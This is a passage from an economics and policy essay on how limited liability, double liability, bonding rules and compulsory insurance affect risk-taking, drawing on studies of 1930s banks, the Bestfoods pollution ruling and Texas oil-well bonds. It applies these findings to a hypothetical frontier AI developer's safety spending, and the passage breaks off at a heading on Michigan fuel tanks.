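Grossman's statewide figures make it hard to separate the effect of the liability rule from the effect of a regional slump. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem using records of about 4,200 state-regulated banks. It pairs six states that had limited liability with neighbours that had double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts, and compares banks of similar size. The paper uses pairs in which national banks had failed at similar rates. Since national banks had double liability everywhere, their failures show roughly how hard the Depression hit each state.

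A bank counted as distressed if it closed, another bank took it over, or it had to raise new capital to replace losses. Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, banks with limited liability were 8.4 percentage points (29%) more likely to become distressed than banks with double liability. They were 20% more likely to close for good and 69% more likely to be taken over, a common way to rescue a failing bank. A difference as large as 8.4 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. When Aldunate and colleagues also used the national banks to adjust for local conditions, the estimated effect was larger but less certain.

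When regulators make a bank hold more capital, it becomes safer partly because its owners have more to lose and partly because the capital absorbs losses. Double liability could not keep a bank open by absorbing its losses, because shareholders paid only after it had failed. The lower failure rate must therefore come from how people behaved, either the bankers who made the loans or the depositors who decided whether to run.

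In 1928, before the crash, the two groups of banks looked equally safe on paper, with similar debts relative to assets and similar cash relative to deposits. Banks with limited liability may have made worse loans, gambled more after their first losses, or suffered more runs because depositors trusted them less. The balance sheets are not detailed enough to show which, and a regulator who relied on them before 1929 would have missed the danger.

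Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, are more sceptical. They argue that double liability gives shareholders more to lose, which should make them more careful, but also protects depositors better, so they have less reason to watch the bank or withdraw their money when it takes risks. Bankers who don't fear withdrawals may then take more risk. Anderson and colleagues tested this on banks in New York, which had double liability, and New Jersey, which did not. They again used national banks for comparison and looked only at members of the Federal Reserve system, which faced the same regulations.

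From 1925 to 1929, banks with limited liability did not differ significantly from the others in capital or cash. During the Depression, deposits at banks with limited liability shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months. Those banks also paid higher interest on deposits throughout, as one would expect if depositors were charging for the risk.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in debts or cash before the crash, and the disagreement is mainly about why deposits left. Anderson and colleagues think depositors ran because they had less protection, while Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left banks that were in worse health. The higher rate of distress under limited liability supports the second view, and it appeared in all eight of Aldunate and colleagues' pairings, including those for New Jersey.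 Some of that distress could still have come from runs on sound banks. On balance, the evidence suggests that double liability made banks safer, but not that it did so everywhere or by a predictable amount.

### Why Congress dropped double liability

Double liability had drawbacks. Mitchener and Richardson cite a finding by Esty that in four states between 1900 and 1919, the stricter the liability, the fewer new banks opened. They also suggest that during the Depression the rule deterred investors from buying shares in new or struggling banks, when banks badly needed capital. No one seems to have estimated whether the safer lending was worth the loss of new banks.

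In the boom of the 1920s, many people with no connection to a bank's management bought or inherited its shares. After 1929 they received demands for money when they could least afford it, because of decisions they had not made. In 1933 Congress removed double liability from newly issued shares in national banks, and most states soon did the same for the banks they chartered. Federal deposit insurance and higher capital requirements replaced it.

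The liability rule better suited earlier banks, whose directors were legally required to own shares, many of whom owned more than the minimum. The people approving loans would therefore also have to pay if the bank failed. Aldunate (2021), in a summary of *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, conjectures that the rule reduced failures mainly through these directors and managers rather than outside shareholders. If so, reviving it for a company with millions of small shareholders would probably do much less.

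Aldunate and colleagues cite several historical studies that checked whether double liability left bank shares in the hands of people with nothing to lose, and found no sign that it did. Critics had feared this outcome around the time New York debated such rules, when Martin Van Buren was governor. Hansmann and Kraakman raise a similar concern about their own proposal for accidents.

### United States v. Bestfoods

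A parent company is a shareholder in the company it owns, its subsidiary, so it normally loses only what it invested if the subsidiary cannot pay for the damage it has done. But unlike ordinary shareholders, the parent can choose the subsidiary's directors, approve its spending and decide how much money to leave in it.

The question of when a parent company should pay more has often arisen under Superfund, an American law that Congress passed in 1980 after chemicals leaked from an old waste dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up toxic sites and charge their owners or operators, even after a site has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, but the EPA's largest claims include $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction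 of what it claimed.

Congress did not say when a parent counts as the "operator" of its subsidiary's site, and federal appeals courts disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, or actually did control it. Others did so only if the court could pierce the corporate veil, which courts rarely do. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent now has to pay only if the court can pierce the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies do not count as running the facility.

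The decision therefore gave parent companies much more protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference to measure how parent companies' liability affects pollution.

### How Akey and Appel measured the effect

Suppose a company owns one plant in California and another in Ohio. Before 1998, a court in California could make the parent pay for a cleanup because it had the power to control the plant, while a court in Ohio could do so only by piercing the corporate veil. Afterwards, both courts applied the same rule. If toxic waste then rose by 10% at the California plant and by 3% at the Ohio plant, the difference of seven percentage points would be an estimate of how much the parent's extra protection in California increased waste. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the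 effect of anything that affects both plants equally, such as a recession or a change in the parent's fortunes.

Akey and Appel made this comparison using plants' reports to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, which covered 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent in the same year and plants that used the same chemical in the same year. They focused on waste that went into the ground, such as in landfills, because Superfund mainly deals with contaminated land. About half the plants were in circuits where parents gained protection.

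Ground pollution by subsidiaries in those circuits rose by 5% to 9% relative to subsidiaries in the other circuits over the five years after the decision. The increase was about 17% where the parent was a publicly traded company. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Pollution of air and water, which Superfund mostly did not cover, did not change significantly.

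Two checks make it unlikely that something else happening in those regions caused the rise. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from *Bestfoods*, did not pollute more. Pollution trends in the two groups of circuits were similar before 1998 and diverged afterwards.

### Less spending on prevention

Akey and Appel's published paper reports that the extra emissions likely came from a fall in abatement (spending or effort to reduce pollution). Plants became less likely to modify their equipment or processes in ways that prevent waste, which usually costs money. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline. The paper found no significant change in plants' output or employment.

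The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The introduction to the final draft of 2020 gives 15% to 17%, while the detailed results imply 16% to 35%. The lower range probably describes all subsidiaries, and the higher range those with publicly traded parents. Those subsidiaries also reacted more strongly in the other tests.

In Shavell's terms, the parent companies' protection reduced care but not the activity level. Akey and Appel explain this by noting that cleanup and prevention costs are often fixed, so they don't depend on how much a plant produces. Cutting them saves money but doesn't make each extra unit cheaper to produce, so it gives the plant no reason to produce more. The extra protection therefore seems to have increased pollution without increasing output or jobs. It may have encouraged companies to open new plants, which these tests would miss.

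Parent companies did gain, as shares in companies with many plants in the affected circuits rose by about 1% more than others around the oral arguments in March 1998, when the judges' questions gave investors a hint of the outcome. The shares did not move again when the Court announced its decision in June, perhaps because investors had already guessed it. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that managers think much about a distant claim unless it affects today's share price. Distant claims seem to have affected share prices here, even though a Superfund bill can take decades to arrive.

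### Which companies polluted more

If limited liability caused the extra pollution, the increase should be concentrated in companies that might be unable to pay, and Akey and Appel found that it was. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-average records of paying suppliers on time, while those with good records did not pollute more. Among parents, the estimated effect was about three times as large for companies closer to financial distress, and about four times as large for companies that had already disclosed environmental cleanups as for those that had not. Such companies may have preferred to spend their cash on more urgent things.

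Pollution rose and prevention fell mainly at companies whose top executives had the most to gain from large swings in the share price. Stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, reward such swings because they make money for an executive if the price rises a lot and cost nothing if it falls.

Subsidiaries also became financially weaker after the decision. The chance that one had a credit score in the high-risk range rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in them, or the subsidiaries may have faced more environmental penalties. Either way, the subsidiaries, which would be liable for future damage, became less able to pay for it.

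These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The two groups of subsidiaries differed in several ways within each subsample, and Akey and Appel advise caution. Some of the differences between strong and weak companies are only marginally significant.

### Objections to the pollution estimates

The main estimate has some weaknesses. Nearly 85% of the records, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, show no ground pollution. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of pounds plus one. With so many zeros, the resulting percentages can depend on the unit of measurement. Akey and Appel report that adding 1,000 pounds instead of one made little difference. Among plants that polluted the ground before the decision, where this problem is much smaller, the increase was 7.5% to 9.6%.

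The law also changed in groups of states, and the data cover only eleven of these groups, called circuits, which makes it harder to judge whether a difference is due to chance. The results hold when Akey and Appel leave out each circuit in turn and when they group the plants by state instead.

*Bestfoods* may also have slightly increased liability in the circuits used for comparison. Courts there had largely ignored the word "operator", but after the decision a parent that ran a plant itself could be liable. If those parents became more careful, their reaction explains part of the gap between the two groups, and the estimate overstates the effect of protection alone.

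Some of the extra pollution could also be a response to weaker enforcement. Knowing that it could no longer hold the parent liable, the EPA may have pursued fewer subsidiaries that were close to insolvency. This would still be a consequence of the decision. The increase might have been larger without a separate law that regulated how operating plants disposed of hazardous waste.

The figures also do not measure harm. Plants report their own emissions in pounds, and a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another. Audits found the reports fairly accurate, within 3% for most industries, but the data cannot show how many people became ill or what the damage cost. The study establishes that companies took less care, but the resulting harm also depends on where the waste went.

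### Whose money was at stake

The three changes in the law exposed or protected different people's property.

| Case | Property that the law exposed or protected | Who decided how much risk to take | Result of less exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England bankers (Koudijs and colleagues) | Wealth of the manager's household | The same manager | Riskier loans and larger losses in a depression |
| Double liability (Aldunate and colleagues) | Shareholders' other property, up to the par value of their shares | Directors and managers, who usually owned shares | 29% higher rate of bank distress |
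| *Bestfoods* (Akey and Appel) | Assets of the parent company | The parent's executives, through the subsidiary's budget | 5% to 9% more ground pollution |

Less exposure to liability led to more risk in each case, and the owners whose protection changed had a good deal of control. The bankers ran their own banks, and a parent company can refuse to pay for its subsidiary's new filters. This supports Easterbrook and Fischel's view that limited liability does less good inside a corporate group than for ordinary investors. A parent already watches its subsidiary closely and does not need protection to spread its savings across hundreds of companies.

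The pollution study also suggests that liability can work even when a company has many owners. Subsidiaries of publicly traded parents, whose shareholders are scattered, reacted most. Shareholders did not need to monitor anything, because executives' pay depended on the share price, which reflected the risk of cleanup costs. This mechanism requires investors to understand the danger, and those who owned chemical companies in 1998 had nearly two decades of Superfund claims to learn from.

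Unlike a factory's neighbours, depositors chose their bank, could withdraw their money and, in New Jersey, received more interest for the extra risk. Making owners liable led some depositors to monitor their banks less closely, which offset part of the benefit. People at risk from a company's accidents were not monitoring its accounts, so owner liability cannot weaken their monitoring. Extra liability for owners should therefore work better for accidents than it did for deposits, provided that the money goes to accident victims and not to the company's lenders.

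### AI work in a subsidiary or joint venture

A court hearing a case about an AI system would start from the ordinary rule behind *Bestfoods*, that a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts merely because it controls the subsidiary. *Bestfoods* itself would not decide the case, because it interpreted a pollution law.

The hypothetical AI developer described earlier has $20 billion at stake, so cutting the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1% is worth $200 million a year to it. If it moved the dangerous work into a subsidiary with $2 billion, and courts respected the separation, the group would have only $2 billion at stake. The same reduction would then be worth $20 million a year to the group, but still $1 billion a year to society. Choosing the subsidiary's directors and approving its safety budget would not by themselves make the developer liable.

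A parent company would be less protected if it did some of the dangerous work itself, because a company is liable for its own carelessness. If a parent trained a model carelessly and a subsidiary only sold access to it, victims could sue the parent for the training. The parent would be best protected if the subsidiary trained, tested and ran the model with its own staff, while the parent provided money and ordinary supervision.

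Liability in joint ventures varies more. If two companies own a corporation that develops a model, each normally has a shareholder's protection, and they would share the loss of the money invested. If they agree to run a project together without forming a company, a court may treat them as partners, who are personally liable for the partnership's debts. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that operated a plant jointly with its subsidiary could also be liable as an operator. Legal form could therefore matter as much as the partners' wealth.

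The pollution study suggests that care would be weakest in thinly funded subsidiaries of companies that are short of cash and pay their executives largely in options. A subsidiary's accounts might give regulators some warning, but the banks that looked sound in 1928 are a reason not to rely on accounts alone. The study also suggests that developers might cut safety work before they increase output. Testing a model before release is largely a fixed cost, like a factory's new equipment, so a protected parent could cut it without selling more of the model. This is an analogy with factories, though, and AI developers may have other reasons to test, such as keeping their customers.

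### Personal liability for shareholders and executives

Double liability would raise the stake of the hypothetical frontier AI developer's owners from $20 billion to $40 billion if each shareholder could owe as much as the company's assets were worth per share. The $400 million safety measure would then just pay for itself. The old formula, based on par value, would not achieve this because many modern companies set the par value of a share at a fraction of a cent. A law would have to use the price that investors paid or the market value instead. It would also face the objection that ended double liability in the 1930s, since pension savers and index funds have no more say over a company's safety than people who inherited bank shares had over the bank's loans.

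Personal liability for executives could be more effective, because an executive bears only a small part of the cost of safety but could lose everything she owns. Suppose she owns 2% of the hypothetical developer, a stake worth $400 million. Her share of the $400 million annual cost of the safety measure is $8 million. The measure cuts the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only $4 million a year to her, so she rejects it. If she were also liable with $500 million of other property, the reduction would be worth $9 million a year and she would approve the measure. Getting the same decision by adding to the company's assets would take another $20 billion.

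The same arithmetic can produce too much caution. An executive who owns only 0.1% of the company bears $1 of every $1,000 it spends on safety. With the same $500 million at risk, she would be willing for the company to spend up to $5.2 billion a year on a reduction in risk worth $1 billion to society. Able people might also refuse the job. A law would have to limit the amount at risk, or tie it to the executive's shareholding, as double liability did for bank directors.

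Companies can also undo a rule that makes managers personally liable. They commonly promise to reimburse managers for legal claims and buy insurance for them. A New England bank's promise to repay a banker's losses would have been worthless once the bank failed, but insurance pays even if the company cannot. A law that aimed to make executives more careful would therefore have to leave part of each claim uninsured. Criminal liability, for which there was a push in the US Senate in 2026, avoids this problem because nobody can insure against a prison sentence or discharge it in bankruptcy.

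The nineteenth-century evidence also comes from an industry where failure was common. A banker in the 1870s could see other banks close and imagine losing his house. An AI executive who considers a disaster very unlikely may heavily discount personal liability, however large it is, which limits how much the law can deter her. Koudijs and colleagues' finding on hidden losses may carry over better to AI companies, since managers of any company learn of bad results before outsiders do. It suggests that exposing executives to later losses could make them quicker to admit a problem, although a rule that punished them for the admission itself might make them slower.

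## Texas oil drillers after a compulsory bond

In 2001, Texas passed a law that made it much harder to operate an oil or gas well without a financial guarantee from someone else, to deal with companies that could not pay for the damage they left behind. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that after the law many small drillers left the industry, exiting firms abandoned far fewer wells than before, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms.

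### Wells that nobody plugs

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak oil and brine onto farmland and gas into the air until someone plugs, or seals, it. The company that operates the well has to pay for the plugging, but only after the well has stopped earning money. A driller with few other assets can leave the well unplugged, let the company go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. Regulators call such a well orphaned.

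Texas had thousands of drillers in this position. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* covers 8,235 operators that reported production between 1996 and 2002. The largest had revenue of $2.3 billion a year, in 2010 dollars, but 40% had less than $86,331 and a fifth had less than $26,601. Plugging a well cost the state $4,000 to $5,000 at the time, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), a briefing for legislators on the bill. At that price, a firm with $86,000 in revenue and ten old wells would have needed about half a year's revenue to plug them.

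The state had already plugged more than 16,500 abandoned wells using a fund that collected fees from the whole industry, so drillers who cleaned up their own wells also paid to plug the wells that others had abandoned.

### What the 2001 law changed

Texas already required drillers to have some form of financial security before 2001, but they could choose a very cheap one. The Texas House Energy Resources Committee's *Bill Analysis* lists the options that legislators created in 1991 and what the 2001 law did to each.

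| Option | From 1991 | Under the 2001 law |
|---|---|---|
| Bond for each well | $2 per foot of depth | No change |
| Blanket bond for all wells | $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on the number of wells | No change |
| Yearly fee for firms with a clean record | $100 | $1,000, and only if bonds were not available at a reasonable price |
| Yearly fee instead of a bond | 3% of the bond | 12.5% of the bond |
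| Claim on the firm's equipment | Accepted | Abolished |

The law also scheduled both fees to end in September 2004, after which drillers would need a bond or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay).

The bonds were surety bonds, in which a third party, the surety, promises for a fee to pay a set sum if a driller fails to plug its wells and clean up its pollution. A firm with eight wells and a clean record had paid $100 a year. Now it had to find a surety willing to guarantee $25,000, or pay the state $3,125 a year, more than a tenth of the revenue of any firm in the smallest fifth.

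*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that sureties set their prices by a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A surety loses money when a driller doesn't pay for the damage it causes, so it has a reason to check the firm's finances before issuing a bond.

### Which firms left

Every Texas driller renews its licence annually, in a month chosen by the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator. The bond requirement applied from March 2002, at each firm's next renewal, so a firm that renewed in March needed a bond immediately, while one that renewed in February had eleven more months.

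Boomhower used this difference to separate the effect of the bond from other changes in the industry. In September 2002, for example, about half the firms had come under the rule, but all faced the same oil price. Firms could not choose their renewal month, and those with different months had similar output and numbers of leases. To measure departures, Boomhower compared firms whose licences came up for renewal just before March 2002 with those whose licences came up just after.

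The share of firms leaving each year rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. The effect was much larger for small firms. These figures cover firms that had been producing since before 1997, and each year runs from March to February.

| Firm size | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
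| Third fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Departures were already rising in 2001, perhaps partly because the law passed that June and some owners left before the deadline. They fell below their old level in 2003, so the rule probably also brought forward some closures that would have happened anyway. Departures did not rise among drillers in Louisiana, which did not change its rules, so a national slump does not explain the jump in Texas. Using the Louisiana drillers for comparison, Boomhower estimated the effect at 7.5 points.

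### Where the production went

When the smallest 80% of firms came under the rule, their oil and gas output fell by about 5%. Output did not fall similarly when firms renewed their licences in the three years before or after, so renewal itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

Much of this output moved to other firms. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. The increase was larger for leases that Boomhower classes as high quality, from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most sales came in the seller's renewal month or the two months before it, so small drillers seem to have sold their leases just as they would have needed a bond. The largest fifth of firms sold leases at the usual rate.

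Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower argues that its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits. That is plausible for a well whose revenue barely covers the cost of pumping, since cleanup alone could cost more than the remaining profit.

### Fewer abandoned wells and fewer violations

After the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.025 wells for each lease they operated, down from about 0.08. The total they abandoned fell from about 16 wells a month to about 3, even though an unusually large number of small firms had just left. When Boomhower gave more weight to firms with more leases, the number of wells abandoned per lease fell by 65% for all firms and by 76% for the smallest 80%.

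Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter, and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Louisiana is used as a comparison.

The figures for violations and blowouts are weaker evidence than those for departures and output. They compare the years before and after the law passed in June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond, so the staggered start does not help isolate the bond's effect. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so it is unclear how many of the avoided blowouts would have been at small firms.

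Boomhower checked the other rules the Railroad Commission adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. But the version of the bonding bill the House considered also required the regulator to set penalties according to a firm's past violations and the seriousness of the new one. Tougher penalties could explain part of the fall in violations. They are a less convincing explanation for the fall in abandoned wells, because a firm about to close has little reason to fear a fine.

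The improvement came both from firms becoming more careful and from careless firms leaving. The American Economic Association notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. By contrast, Akey and Appel found that after *Bestfoods*, subsidiaries cut prevention but did not change their output.

### Drillers that could not get a bond

Some of the drillers that left may have been worth keeping. In 2003 legislators were considering a bill to loosen the rule. Its supporters argued that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price, especially since the September 11, 2001, attacks had made bonds more expensive. The $1,000 option for firms with clean records was supposed to protect such producers, but supporters said bureaucracy had kept all but a few from using it. Opponents replied that the bill's proposed fee would not cover a quarter of the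 cost of plugging one well. Two of the three railroad commissioners testified for the bill and the chairman testified against it, according to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003).

Under the Texas *Natural Resources Code*, drillers can now provide a bond, a letter of credit, a cash deposit or prepaid insurance that covers plugging a particular well, but they can no longer pay a fee instead.

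### Why the best requirement is below the full harm

A bond that thinly funded firms cannot get works much like an asset requirement, which bars parties with less than a set amount of assets from an activity. Shavell analysed such rules in 2005. They keep out the people with the fewest assets, who have the least reason to be careful, but they also exclude some whose gain from the activity would exceed the harm they would probably cause.

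One of Shavell's examples shows the trade-off. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from taking part and one-third would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. Someone with assets of 30 expects to pay only 3 in damages, and will take part even for a gain of 5. If the state requires assets of 50, everyone who qualifies expects to pay at least 5, and no one will take part for a gain of 5. But people who would gain 15 and have assets of less than 50 cannot take part either. A requirement of 100 would shut out more of them without deterring anyone else who should stay out.

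The same reasoning applies to the invented AI developer with $20 billion of assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $400 million safety measure would halve that chance, but only a firm with at least $40 billion at stake would gain from buying it. A $40 billion asset requirement would therefore ensure that every firm allowed to operate adopted the measure, but it would also exclude this developer. Without the measure, the developer's system causes expected harm of $2 billion a year. Excluding the developer therefore makes society $1 billion a year better off if the system is worth $1 billion a year, but $1 billion a year worse off if it is worth $3 billion, even though the developer is careless. In Shavell's model the state can see a party's assets but not its gains or its care, so it cannot tell these two cases apart.

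Raising the requirement to the full $100 billion would do more harm than good. A firm with $95 billion would adopt the measure and expect to pay $1.35 billion a year for the measure and damages together, while the true cost to society is $1.4 billion. It would make the wrong decision only about a system worth between those two amounts, costing society at most $50 million a year. Excluding the firm when its system is worth $3 billion a year would cost society $1.6 billion a year. Setting the requirement slightly below the full harm lets in useful firms at almost no cost, which is why Shavell concludes that the best asset requirement is always less than the harm.

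Companies can also meet an asset requirement by raising money. Shavell mentions a model by Pitchford in which owners do so, and the firm then takes more care because it has more to lose. The invented developer might sell $20 billion of new shares to meet the requirement, and the safety measure would then pay for itself. An asset requirement would look better than it does in Shavell's basic model if investors would supply the money, and worse if they would not. Investors probably would not have supplied it to a driller earning $26,000 a year.

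### Bonds that stayed at 1991 prices

The Texas bond amounts have not changed since 1991. When legislators passed the 2001 law, a $25,000 bond would have paid to plug five or six wells. The average cost of plugging a well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, so the same bond would now pay for less than half of one well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, attributes the state's growing bill to the number and depth of the wells as well as to higher prices.

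Drillers who bond each well separately still need cover of only $2 per foot, while the Railroad Commission estimated in 2024 that plugging cost about $16 per foot on average and $46.48 in one part of West Texas, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). An operator that abandons a 3,000-foot well therefore risks losing a $6,000 bond but avoids about $48,000 in plugging costs. Blanket bonds can provide even less cover per well. An operator with 99 wells needs a $50,000 bond, about $505 per well, and one with 1,000 wells needs a $250,000 bond, or $250 per well.

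Texas drillers have posted a total of $565 million in bonds against an estimated cleanup cost of $37.9 billion, according to an analysis by ProPublica and Capital & Main. Kansas is even less prepared. It still offers an option like the one Texas abolished, a flat fee of $100 a year for firms without recent violations. Seven out of eight companies there choose it, and the state holds less than $13 in bonds per unplugged well.

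Texas had 5,728 orphaned wells at the start of the 2012 fiscal year and 10,029 in August 2025, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). Over those 14 fiscal years, the commission added 35,044 wells to its list and removed 30,743. By April 2026 the list had over 12,000 wells. Legislators have added $100 million for plugging, so taxpayers now pay part of a cost that industry fees used to cover.

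Low bonds don't explain the whole increase. The Railroad Commission attributes much of it to volatility in the energy industry, and the count also rises when an operator lets its annual paperwork lapse, even if it may later renew. Wang (2026), the agency's executive director, writes in *Plugging orphaned wells is a top priority for Railroad Commission of Texas* that operators plug about 86% of wells themselves. Still, a bond worth an eighth of the plugging cost gives a struggling operator little reason to plug its wells. Boomhower's figures on abandoned wells stop around 2009, so they cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

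Sales of old wells make the problem worse. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of well transfers in the United States between 1992 and 2023. Wells with low revenue were especially likely to go to firms with low revenue. Sold wells produced about as much as similar wells that were not sold, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Selling to small firms can make sense because they may run old wells more cheaply, but it also lets a rich company pass the cleanup bill to one that can go bankrupt instead of paying.

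Texas tries to prevent this by refusing to approve a transfer until the buyer has a sufficient bond, even if buyer and seller have the same owner. But the blanket bond makes this rule much less effective, because a company with 20 wells can buy 70 more without increasing its $50,000 bond.

ProPublica describes a New Mexico case that shows where such sales can lead. The wells of a company called Remnant had passed through a series of owners since the 1960s. Remnant arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its wells and those of a related company had earned roughly $2 billion over their lives. Cleaning them up could cost the state $67 million, but the two companies had posted only about $1.5 million in bonds. Armitage, in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*, recommends requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when the owner can afford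 them. Owners would then find it hard to escape the obligation by selling later.

### What a similar rule would do to AI developers

A requirement of the same size for every AI company would probably fall hardest on small ones, as it did in Texas. But a company's risk does not always depend on its size. Two people who adapt a model to screen job applications can treat applicants unfairly, but they are unlikely to cause $100 billion of harm, and a requirement designed for frontier AI developers would needlessly shut them out. Shavell also notes that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can take the risk into account when they buy. A requirement for AI developers should therefore depend on how much harm a particular system could do to third parties.

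Even a well-designed requirement could reduce the number of frontier AI developers. In Texas, the extra departures came to a few hundred out of more than 6,000 firms, and the rest still competed to sell the same oil. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one or two could raise prices, slow useful research and give the remaining companies more power. Shavell's model does not include these harms. The Texas rule also helped because the larger firms that took over had better records. There is much less evidence that large AI developers are more careful than small ones, so regulators should not assume that work would be safer in their hands.

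The rule would also need to cover transfers, because a developer could sell an old model or move it into a subsidiary, and the new owner might have little money to pay for any harm the model does. Texas counts a sale between companies with the same owner as a transfer, and a rule for AI could do the same, provided that each additional model raised the amount required. The rule would also have to count only assets that lenders had no prior claim to. Otherwise, a developer with $40 billion of data centres and $35 billion of secured debt could meet the requirement with very little at stake.

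Setting the amount would be harder than in Texas, where every well eventually needs plugging and the cost per foot is on record. The figures for the invented developer are guesses, and a real regulator might not have much better ones. If the safety measure cut the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point instead of a full point, it would still be worthwhile for society, preventing $500 million of expected harm for $400 million, but a firm would need $80 billion at stake to want it. The $40 billion requirement would then keep smaller firms out without making the remaining ones adopt the measure, unless they had twice that amount. Texas legislators left the bonds unchanged for 35 years even though they could look up the cost of plugging a well, so a fixed dollar amount for a fast-growing industry would probably be out of date much sooner.

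The fall in blowouts suggests that a modest bond can help prevent accidents too, mainly by pushing out firms that no surety will back. This works only if sureties can tell careful firms from careless ones. For drillers, they could do so by checking records of violations. This would be harder with an AI developer that has never had a serious accident, because most careless developers would not have had one either.

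Bonds may be better suited to the predictable costs of an AI company's failure. A developer that closes leaves behind trained model files that someone must delete or protect from theft. It may also leave customers who need to move their systems safely to another provider. This work would come due when the company had no money left, as plugging wells does for a failed driller. A surety could estimate the cost and price a bond to cover it, though the bond would pay nothing to the victims of an accident.

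## Fuel tanks and cyber attacks: when insurance reduces risk

Some companies that could never meet a large asset requirement could still pay a yearly insurance premium. Compulsory liability insurance, which a firm must hold before it may engage in a risky activity, could therefore let in useful firms that an asset requirement would shut out. Whether it also makes firms more careful depends on whether insurers can see what precautions they take and charge careful firms less. Insurers of underground fuel tanks could do this, and leaks fell faster in a state that switched to private insurance than in two neighbours that did not. Cyber insurers mostly could not, and insurers of AI companies now face similar problems.

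### How premiums can make up for missing assets

The hypothetical AI developer, with its $20 billion of assets, refuses the $400 million safety measure because cutting its yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1% reduces its own expected losses by only $200 million. Suppose a law now makes it buy $30 billion of cover, far more than insurers currently sell to any AI company. An insurer that expects to break even charges $600 million a year without the measure and $300 million with it. The measure now saves the developer $300 million in premiums and about $190 million in expected losses of its own assets. The total exceeds $400 million, so the developer adopts the measure.

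If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, it charges $600 million either way. The measure then reduces only the risk to the developer's own assets, which are $19.4 billion after the premium. This makes it worth $194 million a year to the developer, slightly less than without insurance. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. The more familiar kind of moral hazard arises when insurance also covers the developer's own assets. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, it would lose nothing in a disaster, and the measure would be worthless to it unless the insurer could tell whether the developer had adopted it.

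| Required cover | Yearly value of the measure to the developer if the insurer sees it | Value if the insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| $30 billion | $491 million | $194 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, so the insurance has to be compulsory. Without cover or the measure, it expects to pay $400 million a year in damages. With $30 billion of cover, it expects to pay about $900 million a year even after adopting the measure, because it now pays for harm that the victims would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that a party without enough assets to pay for the harm never gains by buying cover, unless it dislikes risk.

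The extra cost also affects the activity level. A product that brings in $700 million a year looks profitable to the uninsured developer but not to the insured one, and it should not go ahead, because it would cost society at least $1.4 billion a year. Insurance discourages such products even if the insurer charges everyone the same, but a flat price can also stop useful ones. If the insurer provides full cover and cannot see whether the developer has taken the measure, the premium would be $2 billion a year. The developer would then abandon a product worth $1.7 billion, although that product would do more good than harm with the measure in place.

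In Shavell's analysis, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care their customers take. If they cannot, either may do better. Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance without liability is therefore unlikely to make AI companies bear their costs.

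### Michigan's fuel tanks

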